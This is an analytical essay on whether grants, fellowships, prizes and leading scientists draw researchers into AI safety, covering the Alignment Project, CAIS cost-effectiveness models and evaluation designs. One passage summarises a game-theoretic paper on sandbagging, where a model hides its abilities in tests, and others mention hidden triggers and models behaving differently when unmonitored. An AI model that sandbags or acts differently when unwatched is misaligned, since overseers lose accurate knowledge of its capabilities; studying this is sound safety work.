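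Some of this decline might come from changes in the targeted topic rather than a return to old topics. The text of a call stays fixed while its topic develops, so a scientist who stays with the topic for five years will gradually use different terms. For example, an AI safety paper from 2026 would resemble a 2019 call less than a 2020 paper would, even if its author had worked only on AI safety since 2020. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the later papers resemble the scientist's own earlier work or the newest work on the targeted topic.

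Laboratories can't easily wait out a gap between grants. Tham (*Science, Interrupted*, 2020) studied NIH grants whose renewal was delayed. In the two years around the delay, the affected laboratories spent over 20% less in an average month and over 90% less at the lowest point, mainly because they spent less on employees. Laboratories with other grants cut back less. So when a safety grant ends, the postdoc who learned the new subject may be gone within months, and a professor has good reason to keep a second grant on the old topic as insurance.

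Sudden growth in funding can cause the same trouble across a whole field. Congress doubled the NIH budget over six years from 1998. In his 2016 review, Myers describes a warning by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen that such a surge can attract more people than the later budget will support. They proposed bridge funding for scientists affected by the shortfall. The aim is similar to that in the earlier critical-mass example, where the money had to last until enough people had joined.

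### Fitting old work to a new call

The Swedish result is weak evidence that winners merely relabelled their existing plans to fit the call. Relabelling would explain why the money produced no extra change in their publications, but the result would be the same if winners and losers had both really changed their research.

Myers's results suggest that relabelling has limits. If changing vocabulary were enough to win a grant, scientists who worked far from a topic could apply with little effort, and many more of them would. In biomedicine, reviewers on a specially convened panel can check an applicant's previous papers to see whether the laboratory has ever handled the relevant virus. Relabelling is probably most common among people whose work is already close to the topic, for whom an honest description differs little from a flattering one.

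How far a grant can redirect research depends heavily on how broadly the funder defines the topic. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus, but the NIH call that covered a Zika vaccine was a general request for countermeasures against selected pathogens, including many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. A laboratory could have won money under that call without working on Zika or misleading anyone.

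Nanotechnology is a much larger example of a broadly defined field. The American government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and defined the subject mainly by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Many chemists and materials scientists already worked at that scale, so they could truthfully call their existing research nanotechnology. A rise in papers using the word is therefore poor evidence that the initiative redirected anyone. To tell whether it did, one would have to compare the same researchers' earlier and later work, as with AI safety papers.

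A funder of AI safety research faces a similar choice. Many existing projects would fit a call for work on "trustworthy AI", but few would fit a call for experiments on whether a model behaves differently when given signs that nobody is monitoring it. Researchers would have less room to relabel existing work to fit the narrower call, but fewer of them would apply.

### More money or more time?

A grant's design, as well as its topic, might encourage researchers to move to new problems. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at the 150 American universities with the most research funding to imagine receiving a grant, of randomly varied size and length, that they could spend on any project. The professors then chose whether the grant would lead them to take on riskier projects, work faster, pursue projects less related to their current research, expand ongoing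 projects, or improve the accuracy of their work.

Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. This suggests that a long grant is no substitute for job security and would do little to make an assistant professor attempt an unfamiliar safety problem. Longer grants and larger grants each led professors to put less emphasis on speed. Professors with larger grants were more inclined to expand their existing work, while those with smaller grants were more inclined to explore new directions. A funder who wants new directions might therefore do better with many modest grants than with a few large ones.

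All these effects were small, though. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30%, a realistic amount, altered the chance that a professor chose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. This makes funding length alone a less likely explanation for the much larger differences between Howard Hughes investigators and other scientists.

Myers and Tham also measured how professors weigh money against time. They assumed that the value of a grant of amount A and duration D is

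$$v = \alpha A^{\gamma} D^{1-\gamma}$$

and estimated γ at about 0.8, so a 1% increase in money is worth nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in duration. The median grant at these universities pays $300,000 over three years. With γ at 0.8, a professor would give up about 7% of that, or $21,000, to have a fourth year in which to spend the rest. The average in the survey was about $50,000 for an extra year, presumably because many of the imaginary grants were larger.

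Fewer than 1.5% of grants in the data lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million, so a funder could offer something unusual by giving a tenured professor a little money for a long time. Most professors apparently wouldn't value such a grant very highly, but those who applied might be the people who want to work slowly on something difficult. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters mostly because it affects who applies.

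The professors were answering a hypothetical question and may not predict their own behaviour well. But the random assignment removes the usual problem that bolder scientists seek out different grants. The grants in the survey had no set topic, so the answers don't show how size and length would affect a targeted call.

### From biomedicine to machine learning

Myers's estimates come from NIH grant calls in the 2000s, and a small change of topic is probably easier in machine learning. Biomedical equipment routinely costs over $100,000 apiece, and much of it is useful only for certain kinds of experiment. The processors that train an image classifier can also run experiments on deception in a chatbot. Programming skills carry over too, and a student can often try a new question without ethics board approval or laboratory animals.

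The non-financial obstacles to changing topic are probably more alike in the two fields. Myers includes scientists' preferences and limited knowledge among them, and cheap equipment removes neither. I expect a topic's similarity to a researcher's existing work to matter more than money in machine learning too, but I don't expect a move of one standard deviation to require the same fourfold increase in funding. The similarity measure would also behave differently, because the vocabulary of machine learning changes so fast that a researcher can seem to have moved a long way just by keeping up with the field.

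AI companies generally pay far more than universities, so a grant that covers a postdoc at the normal academic rate may fail to keep that postdoc, whatever the topic. Paying more can use up much of the grant. Myers's 2016 review cites a study that found that each 10% rise in American government research spending coincided with a 4–5% rise in the wages of scientists in the fields concerned. A later study with more detailed data on academic salaries found no such pattern, and suggested that wages for all graduates had been rising at the time. Neither study covers a field where companies compete as hard for researchers as they do in AI.

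Companies also affect what a professor gives up by changing topics. Someone whose current topic already attracts corporate money and free computing needs a safety grant less, so a funder would have to offer more. Someone whose topic now requires larger models than a university can afford may be looking for a new one anyway, and a fairly small grant could be enough. The average grant needed to redirect a machine learning researcher would hide this difference, so a funder would learn more by asking which groups are running out of questions they can afford to study.

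## What have AI safety grants and programmes achieved?

Funders have run competitions for AI safety research since at least 2015, usually with around ten applicants for every grant. The grants have paid for a good deal of research, but it is hard to tell how many winners changed topic because of the money, since applicants may already have been moving into safety research.

### The money on offer

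The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held the first large competition for AI safety grants in 2015. It received nearly 300 applications and gave about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 projects. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme partly funded by the charity Open Philanthropy. Late that year OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Schmidt Sciences, the charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave $10 million to 27 projects in 2025.

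Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* reports that it recommended $14.5 million in April 2022 for alignment projects on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. In 2025, its *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas. The call encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics, and applicants began with a statement of only 300 words. One winner, Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, received two grants, according to a university notice that Granted AI reposted.

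Open Philanthropy's spending has probably grown a lot, but the available figures don't show by how much. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical safety team's grants at more than $150 million in 2025. The second figure may well include grants that the first leaves out, such as those for founding new organisations, and neither shows how much went to universities.

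Some ways of choosing grantees make newcomers unlikely to get funding. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to academics and independent researchers. It explains in *Grantmaking* that it has little capacity to evaluate applications, so it considers only people nominated by experts with strong track records. Experts in AI safety are presumably more likely to nominate someone already known in the field than to nominate a statistician who has never worked on it.

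The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several charities set up in 2023 with over $10 million, has held open calls. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 winners from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. Only four of the winners are universities. The fund's original manager announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

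Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million (about $79 million) to its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams with expertise in category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) and formal verification (proving that a system meets a specification). These researchers can work on safety with skills they already have. The Alignment Project also sought to draw on researchers' existing skills, but across many more disciplines.

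### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. New partners later brought the total to £27 million, or about $36 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and 59% of the shortlist. The funded projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

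UK AISI made the first step of applying to its Alignment Project fairly easy. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants wrote up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor, an expert whom UK AISI assigned to them. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals. For someone from another field, a month of expert help may help nearly as much as the money, because it supplies the knowledge of the literature that newcomers tend to lack.

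The guidance invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", but it asked applicants to list five earlier outputs relevant to their proposal and made the team's track record one of five criteria. These requirements needn't exclude newcomers to alignment if the panel accepts a track record in the method they propose to use, but they would exclude someone new to both the method and alignment.

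UK AISI's payment terms also seem better suited to planned work than to exploration. It said it would normally pay monthly in arrears, once the grantee had reported on agreed milestones. The Howard Hughes scheme, by contrast, lets its investigators change direction.

OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. But UK AISI's original guidance, written before OpenAI joined the coalition, allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria.

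### Did it draw newcomers by letting them keep their methods?

UK AISI organised its research agenda by discipline, and *Our priority research areas* recommends that readers go straight to the areas that interest them. An economist can find questions about incentives there without first learning how to train a language model. If similarity to existing work matters as much as Myers found in biomedicine, an agenda organised this way should attract more people than a larger grant for an unfamiliar kind of research would.

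The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are a good test case. They specialise in mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people with private information and their own aims do what the designer wants. They have also worked on information design, the study of how the information people receive affects their choices. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* cites their work in both areas as a source of tools for alignment.

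Their project has already produced a preliminary paper. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat an AI system as an agent whose aims and abilities are unknown. One of their examples concerns sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. The designer wants the AI's action a to match the state of the world θ, but the AI has a bias b. Their payoffs are

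$$\text{designer: } -(a-\theta)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{AI: } -(a-\theta-b)^2$$

The designer tests the AI and then decides which actions to permit. A model can understate its ability in the test but can't overstate it. If more capable models are less biased, the designer does as well as if they knew the model's ability and bias, because feigning weakness would only bring a good model tighter restrictions. If more capable models are more biased, a dangerous model gains by looking weak, and the designer can do no better than offer every model the same set of permissions.

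The paper is more than relabelled economics because it addresses an AI safety question: what a test can reveal about a model that may be hiding its abilities. Its quadratic payoffs and general method would be familiar to an economic theorist. It draws on both literatures and credits its Alignment Project grant.

It is less clear whether the grant caused the change of topic. Bergemann was already interested in language models. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a paper on their pricing that Bergemann and two co-authors released in February 2025, five months before the Alignment Project began. Koh, the third author of the safety paper, is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as Columbia. The call may have led an economist to move from the pricing of AI to its control, or it may have paid for a move that would have happened anyway. Bergemann and Morris are also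 senior professors with named chairs, who can take up a side topic at little risk, so their example doesn't show that a grant could persuade an assistant professor.

Other winners also brought methods from their own fields. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Ben Van Roy on a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. It also describes a project led by John Duchi on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its fellows, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, each received $165,000 for one year, with an option to extend for another. Jiang plans to estimate how often very rare language model failures occur, using statistical tools developed in other fields for rare events.

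Not all of the 60 funded teams were new to AI safety. One of the three projects that UK AISI chose to illustrate the range of its portfolio comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safe AI. Counting the newcomers would require checking every team's earlier publications.

Letting researchers keep their methods also makes it easier to fund work they would have done anyway. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford won a grant to test an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) that Silverstein had helped to develop. In one part of the project, they test whether the optimiser can steer training towards better-aligned solutions. In another, they test whether a related change to the model makes training faster and improves performance, which would interest anyone who builds AI. The project may prove valuable for safety, but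 it's a weaker example of redirected research than the sandbagging paper.

Another UK AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, tries to deal with this directly by asking applicants for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding" (UK AISI, *Grants*). This is the right criterion, but applicants have an incentive to say they meet it, and the funder can't observe what they would have done without a grant.

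### A second round that hasn't come

When the British government announced the first winners in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

UK AISI also states there that the first round awarded over £27 million, but in February it had described £27 million as the total available. If the first round did award that much, the average award was about £450,000 and the coalition has spent the money it raised.

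The delay matters most to people who entered the field because of the programme. As in the earlier critical-mass example, they may return to their old topics if the funding stops too soon. Kong and Jiang's initial funding covers only a year. Economists and statisticians working on alignment probably still have few colleagues in their departments who do the same, and a postdoc on a short grant will need to know fairly soon whether there will be another. Other funders, including Coefficient Giving, may fill the gap, but the 60 teams may not stay.

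### Which funders do the papers credit?

The conference classification also recorded which safety funders were credited in safety papers. Of about 2,300 papers with retrievable text, 120 (about 5%) credited Open Philanthropy, 10 credited the Long-Term Future Fund (a smaller charitable fund), and 8 credited the Future of Life Institute. Even if none of the 120 papers would have existed without Open Philanthropy's money, the great majority of the growth must have had other causes, or have come through effects of its grants that don't appear in acknowledgements.

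A funding acknowledgement in a paper shows that a researcher received money, but not that the researcher changed topic. Suppose a professor already plans three interpretability papers, and a grant pays for an extra student who writes a fourth. The professor may acknowledge the funder in all four papers, but the grant added only one and did not change the professor's topic. The funder may also have chosen the professor because of earlier interpretability work.

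Papers also often have more than one funder. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges funding from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. If either grant alone would have been enough, neither was necessary, yet counting papers by funder gives each one credit for the whole paper.

Grants can also have real effects that don't show up in credits. A grant might persuade a professor to teach a course on alignment, and a student who took it might write a safety paper years later on a different grant. The search missed some direct credits too.

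Safety's share of conference papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Three funding programmes came too late to have started this rise, though they may help to sustain it. OpenAI announced its Fast Grants in December 2023, too late to have produced many of the papers submitted to the 2024 conferences. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call came later still, and the Alignment Project announced its winners after the submission deadlines for ICLR and ICML 2026. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants came early enough to contribute to the rise.

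The Future of Life Institute's $7 million grant competition in 2015 clearly didn't start rapid growth in safety research at the three main machine learning conferences, which accepted only nine safety papers in 2019. That count doesn't capture everything the winners did, because it uses a narrow definition of safety and the grants also supported work in law, economics and philosophy.

### The Center for AI Safety's estimates

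In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published cost-effectiveness models of three field-building programmes for machine learning researchers. Field-building means deliberate efforts to get more people to work on a problem. One programme was the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The others were a social event and a workshop on safety, both at NeurIPS.

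The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. The expected number per participant is

$$Q = s\,a\int_0^{60} l(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\,dt$$

Here s is a weight for the type of researcher and a is ability. Over the next 60 years, l is the amount of research the person does, r is its relevance to safety, p is the person's productivity, d is a discount for later research and k is the chance that the person is still in AI. An hour of a professor's research counts as much as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of a doctoral student's or an engineer's counts as much as a tenth of a scientist's hour. An hour of research on hidden triggers counts ten times as much as an hour on adversarial robustness. A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with it minus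 the expected number without it.

CAIS gives a simple example of how very small changes in researchers' work add up to large benefits when they apply to many people for most of their lives. A programme costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers whose work would otherwise have no relevance to safety. It makes their work 1% as relevant as adversarial robustness for 60 years. Ignoring discounts, each researcher produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

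| Programme | Cost | Estimated QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

According to these figures, the social was about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a talented scientist to study hidden triggers, mainly because it cost only about $15 per person. CAIS roughly estimated attendance by counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A commenter who examined the code found an average of about 312 attendees, so each accounts for roughly half a QARY in the model.

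The commenter found this surprising and traced it to an assumption that attending raised the average relevance of a person's research by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257. The calculation also seemed to divide by 400 attendees in one place and use an average of 312 in another. Correcting that inconsistency would change the answer much less than changing the 25% figure, which is not based on any data.

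To produce such figures, CAIS's modellers asked people with experience of the programmes what they believed participants worked on before and after, and combined the answers with CAIS's own judgement of how relevant each research area is. They called this "not a robust method" and suggested that future evaluations compare participants' research records with those of a control group. The existing models instead compare participants with a guess about what the same people would otherwise have done.

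Another critic asked how CAIS had estimated the number of people who changed topic, and wasn't satisfied with the answer. The critic argued that turning intuitions into decisions may help the organisation that has the intuitions, but outsiders learn little else from it. CAIS replied that the ranking of the three programmes doesn't depend much on these numbers, because the assumed effects on participants' research differ only about twofold while the cost per participant differs about twentyfold. That holds only if the effects really are similar, and the critic pointed out that the ranking would change if a workshop led 100 times as many people to change topic as a social did.

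The comparison with direct funding is also uneven, because CAIS assumes that a funded scientist's safety research ends with the grant but that the effects of a social last for years. If the scientist did safety research for ten years, with CAIS's 20% annual discount and no other changes, the 84 QARYs would become about 375, or 750 per $1 million. That is still far below the estimate for the social.

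Socials may still be a good idea. The social cost $5,200, so it needed to produce only about 0.9 QARYs to match the funded scientist's 170 per $1 million. One attendee spending one extra year on adversarial robustness would be enough. That is quite plausible, and a better argument for holding the event than the figure of 29,000. But $1 million would pay for nearly 200 such events, and NeurIPS happens once a year. CAIS notes that socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes.

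The workshop raises the familiar problem of relabelling, because CAIS gave awards to authors who added an analysis of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) to the appendix of their papers. Writing this analysis may lead a researcher to think seriously about the subject for the first time, or it may be an afternoon's addition to a finished paper. Participants' later papers would help to show which happened.

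### Fellowships that feed universities

Fellowships reach people before they have much to lose by changing topic. MATS, a programme in which established researchers supervise newer ones on safety projects, led 48 of the conference papers, slightly more than any other organisation in the classification. The classification counts a paper as led by MATS even if MATS appears only in the acknowledgements, so the 48 may include papers by doctoral students who did most of the work at a university.

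A fellowship can be useful by changing what people study or by giving them time to continue what they were already studying. GovAI, an AI governance organisation, says in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) that some of its fellows entered entirely new areas while others extended their earlier work.

CAIS also modelled student programmes, and its estimates for them were much lower than for the social or the workshop. It estimated 340 QARYs per $1 million for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a student group and 4.7 for Atlas, a $9 million programme. Much of the difference depends on how one values early research. With a 20% annual discount, a year of research today is worth as much as six years of research eight years from now, which is about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because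 it needs more advanced models, a year of research today is worth about a quarter of a year of research eight years from now.

Alumni careers are a poor measure of what a fellowship achieves, because fellowships select people who already care about the subject. Suppose 70% of a programme's fellows work on safety three years later, but so do 55% of the applicants it narrowly rejected. The programme's effect is then closer to 15 percentage points than to 70. These numbers are invented, but alumni figures could easily overstate a real programme's effect by that much.

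### What rejected applicants could show

The Alignment Project would suit this comparison. It has 60 funded teams, 41 that reached the shortlist but didn't get a grant, and about 700 that UK AISI turned down at the first stage. The 41 are the most useful comparison group, because they also passed the first review and worked with a sponsor. FAR.AI's nominated researchers would be harder to study, because a scheme without open applications has no similar list of rejected applicants.

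A researcher would measure how much of each applicant's work dealt with alignment before July 2025, and again after the grants end. The second measurement should wait until then because winners have agreed to produce alignment research and will do so while the money lasts. The measure should use references and methods as well as vocabulary, to catch existing work relabelled as alignment. A difference-in-differences comparison with the 41 unfunded teams would then estimate the effect of winning.

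Suppose alignment makes up 10% of the papers by both grant winners and unsuccessful applicants before they apply, and later 50% of the winners' papers and 35% of the others'. The winners' share rises by 40 percentage points and the others' by 25, so the estimated effect of the grant is 15 points. The rise among unsuccessful applicants could come from the work of applying or from earlier plans. Mancuso and Broström couldn't fully separate these two explanations in Sweden either.

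The panel presumably preferred stronger teams, which might have moved further even without a grant. UK AISI could reduce this problem by giving researchers the panel's scores, so they could compare teams just above and just below the cut-off. Some unsuccessful teams will also have found money elsewhere, which would make the grant look less effective than it was unless the study recorded their other funding.

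The sample is small. If 80% of the 60 funded teams and 60% of the 41 others were still working on alignment three years later, the difference would be 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 38. An effect of 10 points might well justify the cost, but a comparison this small would probably not detect it. Pooling data from several funders' competitions would help, and Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund must also have records of the applicants they rejected.

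A future round could do better by using a lottery for borderline cases. With 101 shortlisted proposals, for instance, the panel might fund the best 40 outright, reject the weakest 21 and draw the last 20 grants at random from the remaining 40. The funded and unfunded proposals in that group would differ only by chance. The funder would lose little by using a lottery, because a panel can rarely be confident that its 60th choice is better than its 61st.

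## Do prizes, leading scientists and industry draw others into a topic?

Prizes, famous colleagues and company interest mostly change how much credit researchers expect from a topic, whereas grants change how much money it brings. Topics grow unusually fast after someone known for working on them wins a prize, although the prize may not be the cause. Leading scientists can also keep newcomers away. In AI safety, the number of papers jumped shortly after two of the most famous people in the field spoke out, but several other things happened around the same time, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

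### Growth after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that were not linked to a prize but had grown similarly in the ten years before the award on six measures, including papers, citations and newcomers.

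They then used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups after the award. The gap in year t is

$$\Delta_t = \log Y_t - \log \tilde{Y}_t$$

where Y is the figure for the prizewinning topic and Ỹ the average for its five matches. For newcomers, the gap after ten years was 0.3129. Since e^0.3129 is about 1.37, prizewinning topics were attracting 37% more newcomers than their matches.

| Measure | Prizewinning topics compared with their matches, ten years after the prize |
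|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Researchers who stay with the topic | 55% more |
| Newcomers | 37% more |
| Star scientists (the most cited 5% of the discipline) | 47% more |

About 46% of the newcomers were publishing their first paper, so they had no earlier topic to give up. The star scientists are more surprising, because they have already put a lot of work into other topics.

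Individual topics varied widely around these averages. Only 60% of the prizewinning topics grew more than their own matches, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance. A prize set up to promote one particular topic therefore has a fair chance of producing no extra growth.

More grant money doesn't seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2,853 topics that had received NIH money. Before the award, these topics had no more NIH funding than their matches, and their number of grants stayed about the same afterwards, yet they still grew faster. The result held when the matches were limited to topics that also had NIH funding. The test leaves out money from companies, charities and other governments, and covers only about a quarter of the topics.

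Extra growth was larger after prizes that were for recent work, were limited to one discipline or came with money. An increase of one standard deviation in the recency of the work went with a 14.6% increase in the citation gap, compared with 1.9% for prize money.

### Do juries pick topics that are about to grow?

A jury of experts may know that a topic is about to take off, in which case it would have grown just as fast without the prize. Jin and colleagues address this mainly by comparing prizewinning topics with topics that had the same record for ten years, including the same number of star scientists. A jury could presumably have honoured those topics instead. They also quote the International Congress of Mathematicians, which has said that its Fields Medal winners were only a selection from a much larger group with comparable impact.

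Matching on past growth can't account for a jury's knowledge of which topics are likely to grow, for example because of a breakthrough last year that few people have yet followed up. Growth is larger after prizes for recent work, but this knowledge could explain that equally well as prizes attracting people. The extra growth also begins in the year after the award, which casts doubt on the prize as its cause, because in many disciplines that is too soon for someone to hear about a prize, change topic, finish a project and publish it. However, the gap continues to widen for ten years, so the prize could still have an effect later.

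Some juries are too cautious to be good forecasters. *Science and prizes* argues that cautious committees often wait for the wider community to endorse a discovery, sometimes until the scientist has died. Deep learning was already the leading technique in AI when Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on it. Matching handles this kind of jury fairly well, because the topic's growth before the prize shows up in the data.

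Jin and colleagues describe the relationship between prizes and topic growth as non-causal and say a firm conclusion may require a natural experiment. One could compare winning topics with those that narrowly lost. Researchers could identify some of the losers from Nobel archives, but these open only after 50 years, so they would reveal little about how prizes work in science today.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

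The clearest evidence that eminent people affect what others study comes from their deaths. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 leading biomedical scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. A death changes who leads a subfield, usually for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. Using the same PubMed algorithm that Myers later used for grant calls, Azoulay and his co-authors identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

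Relative to the comparison group, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield after a star's death, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the outsiders' extra papers had made up for the drop in co-authors' papers. The outsiders' increase was greatest among highly cited papers, with about 38% more in the top 1% by citations and no increase in the bottom quarter.

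Most of the outsiders had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on literature from outside it. Their total output didn't increase, so the new papers apparently replaced papers they would have written on other topics. This is unusually good evidence that an event made scientists change what they study.

Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, but by only 4% after those of the others. The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure.

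A star's co-authors may keep outsiders away even after the star dies. After the deaths of the most cited stars, outsiders published about 14% more papers in subfields where few of the star's co-authors had served on NIH panels, but there was no clear rise where more of them had. Subfields whose members mostly collaborated with one another also seemed to attract fewer outsiders, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because subfields with powerful insiders may differ from others in many ways.

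Topics attract people after a prize and also after the death of their most famous scientist. The earlier model of scientists with unequal resources allows for both, because recognition makes a topic worth more and the loss of a dominant rival leaves more of the credit for everyone else. In that example, an early-career linguist with capital of 4 expected to lose about 0.8 by entering a race against two stronger scholars. The prize for winning was 20, less 5 for the ordinary work she would give up. If the strongest scholar drops out, she expects to gain (20 − 5) × 4/9 − 4, or about 2.7. If both stay but the prize rises to 25, she expects to gain (25 − 5) × 4/19 − 4, or about 0.2.

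This kind of deterrence is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a neglected safety problem, since there is no star to compete with, but it could matter later. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes the literatures on AI safety and AI ethics as insular, with 83.1% homophily, meaning a strong tendency to stay within one's own community. But people with no visible tie to the established safety field wrote most of the recent conference papers, so the field can't have been very hard to enter. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields structured differently from the life sciences. They suggest that newcomers may find it easier to enter fields where people work alone or in very small groups.

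### How topics spread through hiring

A university can also take up a topic by hiring someone who already works on it. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, traced five topics through the 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. They searched the titles of 200,476 papers by 2,583 professors and recorded who in each department first published on each topic. They attributed the topic's arrival to hiring only if that person was a new professor with earlier work on it.

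Morgan and colleagues found 241 cases of a department taking up a topic and attributed 88 (37%) to hiring. Some of those 88 would occur by chance, because a new professor may simply be the first in the department to publish on a topic. They estimated how many by shuffling the paper titles at random while keeping each professor's publication dates fixed.

| Topic | Share of departments that took it up through hiring | Share expected by chance |
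|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

Hiring clearly helped to spread four of the topics, but deep learning was no more likely to arrive through hiring than chance would predict. Morgan and colleagues suggest that deep learning was so popular that many existing professors took it up without a new hire bringing it. To allow for slow publication, they counted work that appeared up to two years after a professor arrived as "earlier" work. They may therefore have credited hiring with a few topics that professors chose in their new jobs.

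In 81% of the cases where a topic spread through hiring, it moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. This is weak evidence about the topics themselves, because almost anything new professors bring with them will move mostly down the rankings. Only 9–14% of professors get jobs at universities more prestigious than the ones that trained them, and 18 departments trained half of all the professors.

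Morgan and colleagues simulated the consequences. In their model, an idea passes from one department to another with probability p wherever the first has supplied the second with a professor. How far the idea spreads depends on

$$p^* = \frac{-p}{\log(1-d)}$$

where d is the prestige group of the department where it started, from 0.1 for the top tenth to 0.2 for the next tenth and so on. An idea from the top tenth with a p of 0.05 spreads about as far as an idea from the fifth group with a p of 0.33. If p measures quality, the second idea has to be more than six times as good.

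The elite departments' advantage largely follows from the assumption that ideas travel along hiring links, most of which begin at a few such departments. When Morgan and colleagues let ideas jump to departments that hiring links didn't reach, the least prestigious departments did somewhat better, but the elite ones kept most of their lead. The simulation also doesn't model preprints and conferences as separate, structured routes, although a student anywhere can read a paper the day it appears.

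AI safety since 2023 probably resembles deep learning more than it resembles the other four topics, because its share of conference papers has grown much faster than departments can hire. Hiring may matter more for small subjects such as control, where one new professor could train several of the few people working on it.

### Industry's pull on academic AI

Companies hire many AI PhDs, write papers with professors and set many of the benchmark records that academics try to beat. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured all three in a 2023 article in *Science*, which MIT Sloan summarises. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Across 20 benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, held the best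 result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

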